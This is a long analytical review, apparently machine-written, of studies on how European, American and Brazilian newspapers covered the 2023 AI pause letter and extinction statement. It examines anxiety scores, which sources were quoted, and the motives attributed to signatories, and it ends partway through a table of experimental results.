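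A change in the mix of newspapers probably explains much of the rise. *La Voz de Galicia*, the newspaper with the lowest anxiety score, published 79 AI headlines before ChatGPT's release, when the study's growth figures imply that all five regional newspapers together published only about 100. Afterwards, *La Voz*'s output doubled, but the *Münchner Merkur*'s grew almost 38-fold and the *Manchester Evening News*'s 27-fold, so *La Voz*'s share of the regional headlines fell from about 77% to 32%. If *La Voz* had a constant score of 2 and the others a constant score of 4, this shift alone would raise the regional average by 37%, from 2.46 to 3.36.

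The researchers' data end on 31 May 2023. They include two months of headlines after the pause letter but only two days after the extinction statement, or about 29 headlines at May's average rate, so the index can hardly show any effect of the statement. The index began to fall in March for both national and regional newspapers, which does not suggest that the letter made headlines more anxious.

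But the index would probably miss such an effect, because it depends heavily on grammar. In the Associated Press headline "Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning", AI is the subject, so the score would be high. DW's "Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'" reported the same event, but its subject is people, so its score would be lower. Many headlines about the pause letter began with Musk's name, which lowers the score both because the subject is human and because he is named. More news about named people who feared AI could therefore have lowered the index.

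### Nuclear comparisons in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil

João C. Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* and *Folha de S.Paulo*, and theirs is the only one of the five studies to include Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's summary, they found comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate change in all three newspapers. Dutch and Brazilian readers therefore came across the idea of AI as a danger on that scale, and not only in translations of American news.

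The summary contains no percentages, so it can't show whether the idea was more common in one country than in another. The comparisons could also date from any time between 2020 and 2023, so they may not result from the extinction statement.

The researchers found more generally that all three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable. Magalhães argues that journalists who treat AI as inevitable serve the interests of the big technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The pause letter's signatories assumed that laboratories could stop for at least six months. If journalists thought AI was inevitable, they may have presented the pause as unrealistic from the start. A researcher could test this by comparing how the three newspapers described the chances of a pause in the first week of April 2023.

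### Four European newspapers in January 2024

For a sample from continental Europe, González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, read 290 articles that mentioned AI in January 2024. The articles came from one newspaper in each of four countries, and the researchers found 271 statements about risk in them. They sorted these by hand into 14 categories, including the following three:

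| Share of each newspaper's risk statements | *El País* (Spain) | *Público* (Portugal) | *Le Soir* (Belgium) | *Le Figaro* (France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 25% | 16% | 10% | 42% |
| General disarray and uncertainty | 22% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| Misappropriation of content | 11% | 24% | 10% | 10% |

Threats to human survival belong to "general disarray and uncertainty", which made up 13% of all the risk statements. But that category also includes stress caused by rapid change, competition between the United States and China, and dangers too uncertain to measure. The 13% is therefore an upper limit for existential risk, and the true share could be much lower. (In one place the researchers give 25% instead of 22% for *El País*, which is probably a slip, since 25% is its figure for manipulation of public opinion.)

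This 13% should be compared with the 3.5% of individual harms in the 27-country study, not the 7.2% of articles. In the Spanish study by García-Orosa and colleagues, 28% of risk mentions were about civilisation and humanity. The 13%, 3.5% and 28% differ mainly because the studies used different categories. The narrowest category includes little besides extinction and loss of control, while the broadest also includes disinformation and espionage. The percentages are therefore not evidence that Spanish journalists wrote about extinction eight times as often as English-speaking ones.

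González-Arias and López-García conclude that national contexts strongly influence how the press presents the risks of AI, but with only one newspaper per country, nationality and politics are impossible to separate. The gap between *El País* and *Le Figaro* is large, but *El País* is centre-left and *Le Figaro* is conservative, and the researchers themselves list editorial line as a possible cause. The four newspapers also had only 271 risk statements between them, so *Le Figaro*'s 2% is probably just one or two statements.

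In January 2024, American newspapers were also accusing OpenAI of using their articles without permission, which helps to explain why *Público* wrote so much about the misappropriation of content. Billions of people could vote that year, and many journalists worried about disinformation. One of the statements in the category that includes human survival came from Jerry Brown of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who said that world leaders were steering towards catastrophe with nuclear bombs, carbon emissions, dangerous pathogens and AI. The quotation resembles the extinction statement, which also mentions pandemics and nuclear war, but it would probably have appeared without it, because the *Bulletin* warns of global catastrophe every January, when it sets its Doomsday Clock.

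The study would be better evidence of a lasting effect if the researchers had also coded articles from January 2023, before either text existed. It shows only that threats to human survival were at most a small part of what *Le Figaro* and *Le Soir* wrote about AI's risks seven months after the extinction statement. Such threats may have been more common in *El País*'s coverage, but *El País* may be an unusual newspaper, since it was also the only one of Sanguinetti and Palomo's five national newspapers whose anxiety score rose after ChatGPT's release.

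## Who was quoted and how much doubt was reported

Some critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement doubted that AI could cause human extinction. Others doubted that this danger deserved priority over the harm AI was already doing, or that a pause would work. A person can hold any one of these doubts without the other two. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still call it a priority, because a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. Someone else may think extinction is quite likely but a pause is pointless, because at least one laboratory would keep training AI models.

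A few comments on the pause letter show how much the word "critic" covers:

| Person | Comment | What the comment puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, linguist | Parts of the letter are "unhinged AI hype" | That AI is as powerful as the letter implies |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian, former White House adviser | A good pause would also cover systems already in use | That future systems should come first |
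| Johanna Björklund, AI researcher | There is no need "to pull the handbrake" | That a pause is necessary |
| Margaret Mitchell, AI ethics researcher | Nobody can tell what counts as more powerful than GPT-4 | That laboratories could apply the pause |
| Peggy Noonan, columnist | Six months may not be enough | That the pause is long enough |
| James Grimmelmann, law professor | Musk's signature is "deeply hypocritical" | Musk's sincerity |

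A researcher who only counts critics would group Noonan, who wanted more caution, with Björklund, who wanted less. The researcher would also count Grimmelmann, even though his remarks about Musk are compatible with believing that AI might end humanity.

Björklund's and Mitchell's objections don't apply to the extinction statement, because it proposes no pause. If reporters quoted fewer critics in May than in March, that may be because the statement gave critics less to object to, rather than because reporters had become more trusting.

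### Several doubts in one article

The AI researcher Nuria Oliver (2023) raised several of these doubts in *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece that *El País* published on 3 May, five weeks after the pause letter became news. Her main objection is that existential risk should come after other problems, including privacy violations, algorithmic discrimination, the low wages of people who label training data in developing countries, the carbon footprint of large models, and the power of a few companies and their owners.

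Oliver writes that issues including privacy, discrimination, wages, manipulation and false content are "noticeably absent" from the letter. This is fair for the first three, but the letter's signatories addressed the last two when they asked about machine-made propaganda and called for watermarks on synthetic material.

She has two practical doubts about the pause. The first is that OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4 that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning, a complaint Mitchell shared. The second is that six months was too short to work out how to govern AI, since the European Union had already spent more than two years on its AI Act. That doubt is weaker than it looks because the signatories set aside the six months for common safety rules, not for finished laws.

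Oliver says the least about whether extinction is possible. She asks whether humanity truly faces an existential threat, and her tone suggests she thinks not, but she doesn't argue about what future systems could or couldn't do. Instead she criticises longtermism, which she believes influenced the letter and which holds that protecting the very long-term future is among the most important moral tasks. She describes its idea of progress as trillions of digital "post-humans" living in a computer simulation. Readers can reject that future and still worry about extinction, because extinction would also kill everyone alive today.

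A coder would record Oliver as a local critic, because she runs a research centre in Alicante and wrote for a Spanish newspaper. But her doubts came partly from abroad. She refers readers to a reply by Bender and other researchers whose work the letter had cited.

### A month of ethical debate in Spain

*El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público* (González-Arias and López-García, 2024) examines how twelve Spanish newspapers covered the ethics of AI from 23 April to 23 May 2023. Oliver's article appeared in the middle of this period, which falls between the two warnings. The period includes Hinton's departure from Google, Altman's Senate testimony and later discussion of the pause letter, but no reaction to the extinction statement.

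The researchers narrowed their material down in four steps:

1. They searched the Factiva archive for "IA" in six traditional and six online-only newspapers, and found 912 articles.
2. They used an AI feature of ATLAS.ti, a program for analysing texts, to tag passages by subject. It attached 12,405 tags to 9,408 passages.
3. They kept the tags that contained a form of the word "ética" (ethics). This left 67 tags and 327 passages.
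4. They read the passages, split some and added others, which brought the total to 344 quotations.

The third step matters most because a warning that AI might kill everyone entered the sample only if the software had tagged it with a word for ethics. The sample excluded warnings tagged "existential risk" instead. The 344 quotations are less than 4% of the tagged passages, so they may cover different subjects from AI news in general. González-Arias and López-García accept that they may have missed parts of the ethical debate, but believe their systematic search represents it well.

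The step also weighted the newspapers very unevenly. *El Confidencial* supplied 71 quotations from 57 articles, while *ABC* supplied 18 from 159. Either *El Confidencial* wrote far more about ethics or the software recognised its vocabulary more easily.

The risk that AI destroys humanity and the need for ethical standards were the most common themes, at 11.5% each, followed by malicious use of AI at 10.1%. The published percentages for all fourteen themes fit a total of 375 entries, so the researchers evidently filed some of the 344 quotations under two themes. On that basis, each of the top two themes has 43 entries.

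Experts and scientists were the largest group of speakers (33.3%), ahead of the newspapers and their own writers (22.3%) and representatives of technology companies (20.3%). Politicians made up 5.7%, and civil society only 1.5%. The researchers conclude that the big technology companies were predominant as sources, but in their own figures the companies came third. The companies were far more prominent on some subjects than on others:

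| Share of each group's entries | Experts and scientists | Newspapers and their writers | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of humanity | 6.4% | 10.1% | 25.7% |
| Technological determinism | 8.8% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| Malicious use | 8.0% | 19.0% | 8.1% |
| Treating machines as human | 16.8% | 5.1% | 2.7% |

The percentages work out to 19 of the 43 entries on the destruction of humanity from company representatives and 8 from experts. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap if the quotations were independent, but they may not be, since several could come from one interview. The counts also depend on how the researchers classified a few people. Hinton, for example, had just left Google, so a coder could reasonably have counted him as a scientist or as a company representative.

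Spanish readers had therefore already seen people from technology companies discuss the end of humanity before the heads of three laboratories signed the extinction statement. Not all of those people were asking for caution. The theme also covers autonomous weapons and the rivalry between the United States and China. One speaker in *El Confidencial* called language models potentially dangerous but crucial against an adversary, and argued that the West had to invest in them, which amounts to a call for faster development. The 11.5% measures how often the subject came up, and some of the people who raised it did not fear extinction.

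Doubts about the pause appear under "technological determinism", the idea that nobody can stop a technology. A speaker in *La Razón* said on 19 May that a halt would never happen, because Google feared Facebook and the United States feared China. Oliver also criticized the pause, so a count of its critics would group her with this speaker. But she rejects the idea that the race is inevitable and blames the companies' decisions and slow institutions.

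Company representatives were also the group most likely to speak about technological determinism. The totals don't show how many of them said both that AI might destroy humanity and that nobody can stop it. The theme is broad enough to include a remark by Spain's science minister, Diana Morant, that machines will do what people tell them to do, which is closer to a rejection of determinism.

The theme of humanity's destruction made up 15.3% of entries from traditional newspapers and 7.6% of those from online-only ones. Traditional newspapers also relied more on experts, who supplied 40.1% of their voices, compared with 26.3% online. Experts seldom talked about the destruction of humanity, though, so quoting more of them should have made the theme less common. González-Arias and López-García suggest that traditional newspapers prefer dramatic global subjects. But the gap is about 29 entries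 to 14, and a couple of long interviews in *La Vanguardia*, which supplied 70 of the quotations, could account for much of it.

### Developers and scientists in German newspapers

In Germany, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* by Lüders, Promies and colleagues tested the common complaint that business dominates the debate about AI. The researchers collected 905 articles on text-generating AI, published in ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and 1 April 2024. A program picked out people's names, and a coder classified those whom journalists had quoted. They found 1,247 speakers who had said something about language models, counting anyone quoted in several articles once for each article.

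Almost equal numbers of speakers came from companies (375, or 30.1%) and science (372, or 29.8%). Politicians and officials made up 12%. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32 times, together only about 5% of the total.

The balance changes when speakers are divided by what they know. Lüders and colleagues distinguish three main types of expert:

| Type of expertise | What the person can do | Speakers |
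|---|---|---|
| Performative | Develop AI systems | 301 |
| Moral | Judge the ethical and social consequences | 182 |
| Epistemic | Study and explain how the systems work | 150 |

About four-fifths of the performative experts came from companies, while almost all the epistemic experts were scientists, so readers heard from twice as many people who build AI as people who study how it works. This imbalance affects coverage of whether extinction is possible, because epistemic experts are best placed to check developers' claims about the technology and have no product to sell.

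The label "expert" needs some caution because the coder could assign it based on a person's position. The researchers give the example of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that AI is "more profound than electricity or fire". If he also says something about language models in the article, he counts as an expert in developing them, however good or bad the remark is. An executive who warned of extinction would count in the same way, although building a system does not make someone an authority on whether it could end civilisation. The researchers also acknowledge that two coders agreed too little on this variable for firm conclusions.

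Until April 2023, people who used AI or suffered from its effects were quoted most often. That month, they made up 15.3% of the 131 people quoted, behind performative experts (35.1%) and moral experts (18.3%). Lüders and colleagues tentatively link this shift to the pause letter, which may have made journalists see ChatGPT as a possible danger instead of a handy tool.

That explanation is plausible, but the increase in April was mainly in developers. Over the whole period, performative experts (the developers) made up 24% of speakers and moral experts 15%. At those rates, April would have had about 32 performative experts and 19 moral experts, but it had 46 and 24. The five extra moral experts could easily be due to chance, but the fourteen extra developers probably are not. The release of GPT-4 in mid-March would also have given journalists a reason to call developers. The researchers know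 of no event that could explain why moral experts then became the leading type from July to September, so the mix can evidently shift without a letter.

### Present harms as a separate subject

A second German project, using a different method, found much less balance. Grittmann, Brink and Kann (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs*, collected 2,217 articles about AI from nine outlets between December 2022 and November 2023. AI companies and their mostly male representatives were especially prominent, while scientists, politicians and civil society appeared much less often.

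The two results can both be right. Grittmann and colleagues used software to count how often articles named people and organisations, while Lüders and colleagues counted only people whom journalists quoted. A story about OpenAI's new product might mention Altman five times and quote one professor. Grittmann and colleagues also included articles about every kind of AI, including a lot of business news about product launches and appointments. The count of quoted people is the better guide to how much doubt readers encountered.

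About a quarter of the 2,217 articles dealt with the social consequences of AI, as did almost 45% of those in the left-wing daily *taz*. Brink and Grittmann looked more closely at about 600 of them in *Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz*. Many of the subjects match Oliver's list. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on an algorithm that had given black patients lower priority for transplants, and *Die Zeit* on women in poorer countries who do badly paid and distressing work for AI companies.

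The people who raised the issue of discrimination were mainly scientists, often women, along with philosophers, activists, artists, trade unions and organisations such as AlgorithmWatch and Human Rights Watch. But even in these 600 articles, people from business and politics were in the majority. Some of the coverage depended on events, as coverage of the two warnings did. Brink and Grittmann cite five outlets that reported on 30 August 2023 what Germany's anti-discrimination commissioner, Ferda Ataman, had said about AI.

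The researchers selected all 600 articles because they discuss inequality, so the number of articles doesn't measure how many German journalists doubted that extinction deserved priority. An article expresses that doubt only if it compares extinction with other dangers, as Oliver does, and an article about transplants that never mentions extinction makes no such comparison. But the articles do show that German journalists had the material for the comparison and knew whom to ask about it.

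### Five British articles

The closest study of how the British press wrote about existential risk is a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, searched newspapers from ChatGPT's release to 30 May 2023 and kept 196 relevant articles from 33 titles. Most mentioned existential risk only in passing. She then analysed the language of five articles that she had chosen for their variety:

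| Newspaper | Type of article | How it deals with existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Daily Mail*, 29 March | Long feature on the pause letter and other dangers | Presents the danger as real and suggests abandoning AI development |
| *The Guardian*, 15 May | Opinion piece by a novelist | Calls talk of extinction "silly" and "a distraction" |
| *The Times* | Opinion piece by two Oxford professors | Offers six ways to contain AI and warns against over-regulation |
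| *The Herald*, 29 May | Political analysis from Scotland | Mentions an "existential threat" briefly, then turns to disinformation and Scottish industry |
| *The Independent*, 31 May | News report on the extinction statement | Reports the warning with quotations from prominent people |

The *Guardian* writer, Stephen Marche, argues that an AI apocalypse is neither possible nor a priority. He compares the excitement to earlier claims about cryptocurrency and wants more attention paid to problems such as the effect of social media on mental health. As Horváthová points out, he still ends by describing AI as an "alien" that its own engineers do not fully understand. That description is hard to reconcile with his confidence about what AI cannot do.

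The *Daily Mail* feature went well beyond the pause letter, whose signatories did not ask anyone to give up on AI. The feature's writer called Musk and Steve Wozniak "tech world luminaries" and stated, as the newspaper's own claim rather than the signatories' belief, that "the potential for AI-induced mass destruction is already here".

*The Independent* changed the meaning of the extinction statement in a smaller way. Its headline was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", but the signatories had said only that both risks deserve to be global priorities, which doesn't imply that they are equally likely or equally bad. According to Horváthová, the article also includes a wish for AI systems that are "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", which is wording from the pause letter.

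Horváthová concludes that British newspapers sensationalise existential risk and let prominent industry figures shape the story. Her reading of the *Daily Mail* feature supports this, but five articles are too few to establish it for the whole press, and one of them attacks the idea of existential risk. She chose the articles to cover different views, so their proportions don't show how common each view was. She also says that she opposes the focus on distant AI dangers, and she uses critical discourse analysis, a method for finding ways in which language serves the powerful. Another reader might describe the *Herald* article as sensible local reporting.

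Horváthová observed that most of the five writers treated academics and technology executives as a single group of "experts", so readers could not tell whether a warning came from someone who studies AI or someone who sells it. She also found that all the writers' sources were men from rich countries. This fits the German finding that women were often the ones to raise discrimination. Journalists who looked only for people with views on extinction may have missed these women.

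In a larger British study that Horváthová cites, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins found that 37% of AI headlines in the first five months of 2023 were about impending danger. But danger is a much broader category than extinction, and headlines have little room for a second opinion.

### Critics in reports of the two warnings

On the first day of pause letter coverage, the kind of doubt readers saw depended largely on which version of the Reuters report their newsroom received. Readers in India and Utah saw Björklund's doubt that a pause was necessary, while readers of a Jamaican site saw Grimmelmann's attack on Musk. Other versions included neither critic. None of the named critics came from the outlet's own country, and only Grimmelmann was American.

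The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* quoted no critic either. In Italy, *La Repubblica* interviewed a local signatory, Domenico Talia, who said that innovation cannot be stopped, an argument that critics in Spain used against the pause. A coder who looked only for opponents of the letter would miss this doubt from a supporter.

How early an article quotes a critic can matter as much as whether it quotes one. The paywall at Malaysia's *The Star* hid everything after the second paragraph, while KSL put Björklund's doubt in a large pull quote that even people skimming the page would see.

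Much of the doubt about the pause letter appeared after the first reports. Reuters made the critics its main subject on 31 March, two days after its first report. Oliver's article followed after five weeks, and Marche's after almost seven. Comparing only first-day reports would therefore make the press look more credulous than it was. But readers of a first report did not necessarily see the second, and an editor who printed one agency story did not have to print the next.

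The *New York Times* included sceptics in its first report on the extinction statement, and the digest on a Mexican university's website kept them. Horváthová's analysis of the *Independent* report mentions supporters such as Hassabis, Altman, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, but no opponents. Two reports are too few to show whether American journalists were more sceptical than British ones.

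Newspapers can also remove doubt when they rewrite a foreign story. Ten Spanish newspapers rewrote the *New York Times* interview with Hinton and dropped almost all of its opposing views. Cutting a critic is an easy way to shorten a story because it leaves the main point intact. Editors in any country might do this, and it would make their reports look less sceptical than the originals even if the editors had no opinion on AI.

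### When nobody disagrees

Quoting only signatories can be a sign of deference to famous names. Horváthová reads the *Independent* article this way. In her view, the journalist presented industry leaders without questioning their intentions, which let them shape the story and possibly avoid scrutiny. Companies were prominent in Spanish coverage and developers in German coverage, so it is plausible that journalists often turned to the same kind of person.

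A report that quotes no critics can still be a fair account of what happened. The news was that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and a journalist can establish that without quoting a critic. Adding a sceptic to every warning can mislead readers. In climate reporting, journalists who gave equal space to scientists and deniers made a settled question look open.

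The comparison with climate change is limited because AI researchers had not reached a similar agreement. Yann LeCun of Meta had not signed the statement, and Bender and Oliver had objected to the pause letter. In May 2023, many leading researchers took the risk of extinction seriously and others did not. One sentence would have been enough to convey this, even in a report as short as the *Independent*'s, which was 439 words long.

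Journalists therefore have a strong claim to fairness when they report who signed and what they wrote, but a weak one if they also present the danger as fact. By this standard, most of the *Independent* report is defensible, but its headline is not. The *Daily Mail* feature fails more clearly because its writer adopted the warning and then added to it.

A researcher could test whether a newsroom is generally deferential by looking at how the same journalists cover optimistic claims from the same people. If they also print an executive's promise that AI will cure diseases without asking a doctor, they probably defer to executives on everything. If they question the promises but not the warnings, then something about the warnings, such as the scientists who signed them, made the journalists less likely to seek a critic.

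## Why reports said the signatories had signed

Journalists and commentators who did question why people had signed the two warnings mostly chose from five explanations:

| Explanation | What the signatory would gain | Where it mainly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | A smaller danger, like everyone else | Both texts |
| Gaining time | A chance to catch up while a rival waits | Pause letter, chiefly about Musk |
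| Publicity | A reputation for building something immensely powerful | Extinction statement |
| Favourable rules | Requirements that large companies can afford and small ones cannot | Extinction statement |
| Distraction | Less attention to the harm AI already does | Both texts |

Searches found no study that counted these explanations, so the last column is based on the articles discussed below. A coder should be able to record more than one motive for the same person, since someone may be frightened of AI and still profit from saying so.

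Two of the accusations conflict, because a company that seeks favourable rules wants regulation, while one that distracts politicians usually wants to avoid it. Both can be true of the same company only if it wants rules for future models that few firms could build, but none for the products it already sells.

### Why Musk's supposed motive did not fit Altman

A pause would have affected companies unequally, because the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI, as the leader, had the most to lose because it would have had to wait. A company six months behind could have kept training until it matched GPT-4, and a newcomer might have lost nothing.

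On 17 April, less than three weeks after the letter became news, *20 Minutos* suggested that Musk could have signed it as a tactic to buy time for X.AI, the company he had launched to compete with OpenAI. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* quotes the article.

The timing makes the suspicion reasonable, but Musk's behaviour also fits sincere fear of AI. He had been warning publicly about AI since 2014, and he gave money to the Future of Life Institute years before he had a chatbot company to protect. He also did not write the letter, so his motive explains at most his own signature, and thousands of other people signed.

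The suspicion that signatories wanted time to catch up made no sense in May, because the extinction statement did not call for a pause and Altman's company was already ahead. Critics needed a motive that suited a market leader. One possible motive was publicity, because warning that a product might end humanity makes it sound very capable. Another was favourable rules, since Altman had told the Senate two weeks earlier that he wanted a licensing agency for the most powerful models.

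Company representatives were also the largest group speaking about AI's risks in May in the six Spanish outlets that García-Orosa and colleagues studied. They had 47 mentions, compared with 30 for governments and regulators and 28 for journalists, but ranked third over the whole year. The new accusations in May probably arose more because of who was giving the warnings than because journalists had generally become more suspicious.

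### Seven passages from Spain

García-Orosa and colleagues quote seven passages about the interests behind talk of AI's dangers, or about the people who spread it. They come from five articles, all published in 2023:

| Date | Outlet | Who makes the claim | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | *20 Minutos* | The reporter | Musk may have wanted to buy time |
| 2 June | *El País* | The reporter | Companies like OpenAI may prefer politicians to debate a future apocalypse, not laws that limit them now |
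| 2 June | *El País* | Émile Torres, Leibniz University Hannover | The focus on AI gives AI companies "a kind of free pass" |
| 5 September | *El Confidencial* | Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | Companies gain from a split between people worried about fairness and people worried about extinction, because it helps them avoid regulation |
| 5 September | *El Confidencial* | Daniel Schoenberger, former Google lawyer | "These guys" benefit from the hype |
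| 16 October | *El Mundo* | Not named in the study | The industry wants people to feel powerless so that they will not regulate it |
| 26 November | *El País* | Marc Andreessen, Silicon Valley investor | People who fear AI resemble an apocalyptic cult |

Only the first two give a motive for signing. The *El País* reporter, writing three days after the extinction statement, called his "one possible explanation". Torres and Schoenberger describe who benefits, but they don't claim that anyone signed for that reason. Andreessen's remark is closer to an accusation of sincere but irrational belief, and as a technology investor he had his own reasons to dislike strict rules.

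At most three of the seven passages could also express a Spanish journalist's own view. *El Confidencial*'s article was a translation from the *Wall Street Journal*, so the remarks by Tegmark and Schoenberger are evidence of what a Spanish editor chose to print, not of what Spanish journalists thought. Torres is an American philosopher at a German university.

Tegmark's remark suggests that the signatories of the two texts were not a single camp. He ran the organisation behind the pause letter, and he was accusing AI companies of exploiting a quarrel among their critics. The heads of some of those companies had signed the extinction statement.

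García-Orosa and colleagues conclude that some company representatives could be promoting the idea of existential risk for their own interests. The passages show that this accusation was circulating in Spain, but they are poor evidence that it was true, because most of the people making it could only infer the companies' intentions. The researchers also don't report how many of the articles they studied included the accusation, so it could have been common or rare.

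### Hype, doomsday and Frankenstein

The American magazine *Popular Science* made the accusation the main subject of *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, its report on the extinction statement. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it distracted the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" and said they were bluffing, but he concluded in an email to the magazine that most of them "mean well".

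DAIR first published its response after the pause letter and circulated the same text again on the day of the extinction statement. Its argument about present harms applied to both because it did not depend on who had signed. The argument about self-serving hype fit the extinction statement much better than the pause letter.

But if talk of extinction were simply good publicity, we would expect the heads of other large AI companies to have signed too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, although his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed. Meta's leaders did not sign. Hinton and Bengio did, and neither was selling a chatbot. Critics could reply that Meta shared its models openly and a licensing system would have hurt it, so not signing helped Meta as much as Altman's signature helped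 OpenAI. Self-interest explains the pattern of signatures fairly well, but the pattern would look much the same if people's beliefs had determined which companies they founded and how they ran them.

Some British commentators also called the warnings a distraction. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply to critics of existential risk, quotes an editorial in the London-based journal *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editors called such narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive". In the quoted lines, they object to the effect of the warnings but do not say that anyone intended it. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2023) opened his April commentary on the pause letter with Frankenstein and the folly of giving machines human-like intelligence, which directs attention to the technology before anyone's business interests.

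Searches found no German news report that ascribed a hidden motive to the signatories, though this may only reflect the limits of the searches. The nearest German item is *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, an invitation from the Berlin think tank SNV to a discussion with Tegmark on 27 April. The organisers wanted to know how Europe could turn the idea of a pause into practical policy, which suggests they took the proposal at face value. But an invitation to an event with Tegmark is hardly typical of German journalism.

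### Cédric O's reading, and his company

Cédric O, France's secretary of state for the digital economy until 2022, took the companies' calls for regulation as a reason to believe the warnings. In his mid-May commentary *Bridging the AI Regulation Gap* (2023), he wrote that nobody should underestimate the warnings by the pause letter's signatories and Hinton, because "demands for government intervention rarely originate from tech companies". Critics of the companies drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If companies normally fight regulation, one that asks for it either is genuinely afraid or expects to gain from it, and we can't tell which from the request alone.

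O then described the European Parliament's version of the AI Act as a de facto ban on developing large language models in Europe. He used the letter's call for laboratories to pause as an occasion to suggest that the EU pause its own AI legislation while it agreed a common framework with the United States.

He also had a business interest in the outcome. The Prairie Institute, a French AI research center, describes him as a non-executive co-founder of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, and as a board member of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy. Mistral was founded in April 2023, a few weeks before the commentary appeared. A ban on developing such models in Europe would have directly harmed Mistral's business.

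The outlets that published the commentary don't seem to have told readers this. The Irish magazine *Business & Finance* identified O only as a former secretary of state. In the commentary, he mentions negotiating two EU laws but doesn't name a company. Gulf Times' *Bridging the AI regulation gap* changed "I" to "we" in the sentence about the laws, which makes the one relevant role he mentioned less clear.

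Editors had some excuse in May, when Mistral had not yet announced any funding or released a model, but less by 18 July, when the *Jordan Times* reprinted the piece, because news of the company's first large investment had come out in June. O's interest is the same kind that journalists held against Musk, and a researcher who records only the motives of people who warned about AI would miss it. That interest doesn't make O's arguments about productivity or transatlantic cooperation wrong.

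### What early signatories said about themselves

In *Why They're Worried*, a student paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including computer scientists, law professors and company heads on five continents.

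Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who ran a British research and development company, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Such low expectations count against the idea that these signatories wanted to gain time. Tegmark himself told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4.

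Many did not even agree with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the famous names gave the letter "a potential for public impact". The signatories mainly wanted to reach three audiences:

- **Developers:** Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not.
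- **Regulators:** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.
- **The public:** James Koppel, a software engineer who did fear extinction, wanted to persuade even one more person to take the risk seriously.

Koppel was in the minority, as most of the signatories did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They talked about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for content moderators in poorer countries. Some signatories shared the concerns of critics such as Nuria Oliver and were evidently not trying to hide present harms. They fit the category "sincere fear" only if it includes fear of things other than extinction.

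Other signatories gave similar reasons in Friends of Europe's *The world needs a time out on AI development*, arguing that the EU's AI Act would come too late and would not be enough to protect democratic institutions and fundamental rights.

The interviews are a weak test of hidden motives. Only 26% of the people contacted took part, and people with something to hide had the least reason to reply. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of criticism, when "I never expected a pause" was also convenient to say. Every interviewee approved how the paper represented them. The named participants did not include Musk or the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the paper was finished too early to cover the extinction statement. It is good evidence that reporters could not infer ordinary signatories' motives from Musk's, but it provides almost no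 evidence about Altman's.

### Did the warnings distract anyone?

The charge of distraction is a claim about both intention and effect, and researchers can test the effect without knowing anyone's intention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not choose them to suit the results.

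| Study | Date in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the United States |

The study had four groups of participants. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

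If existential headlines distract readers, people who read them should worry less about immediate harms than people who read nothing. The main comparisons between those two groups were:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 |
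| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 |
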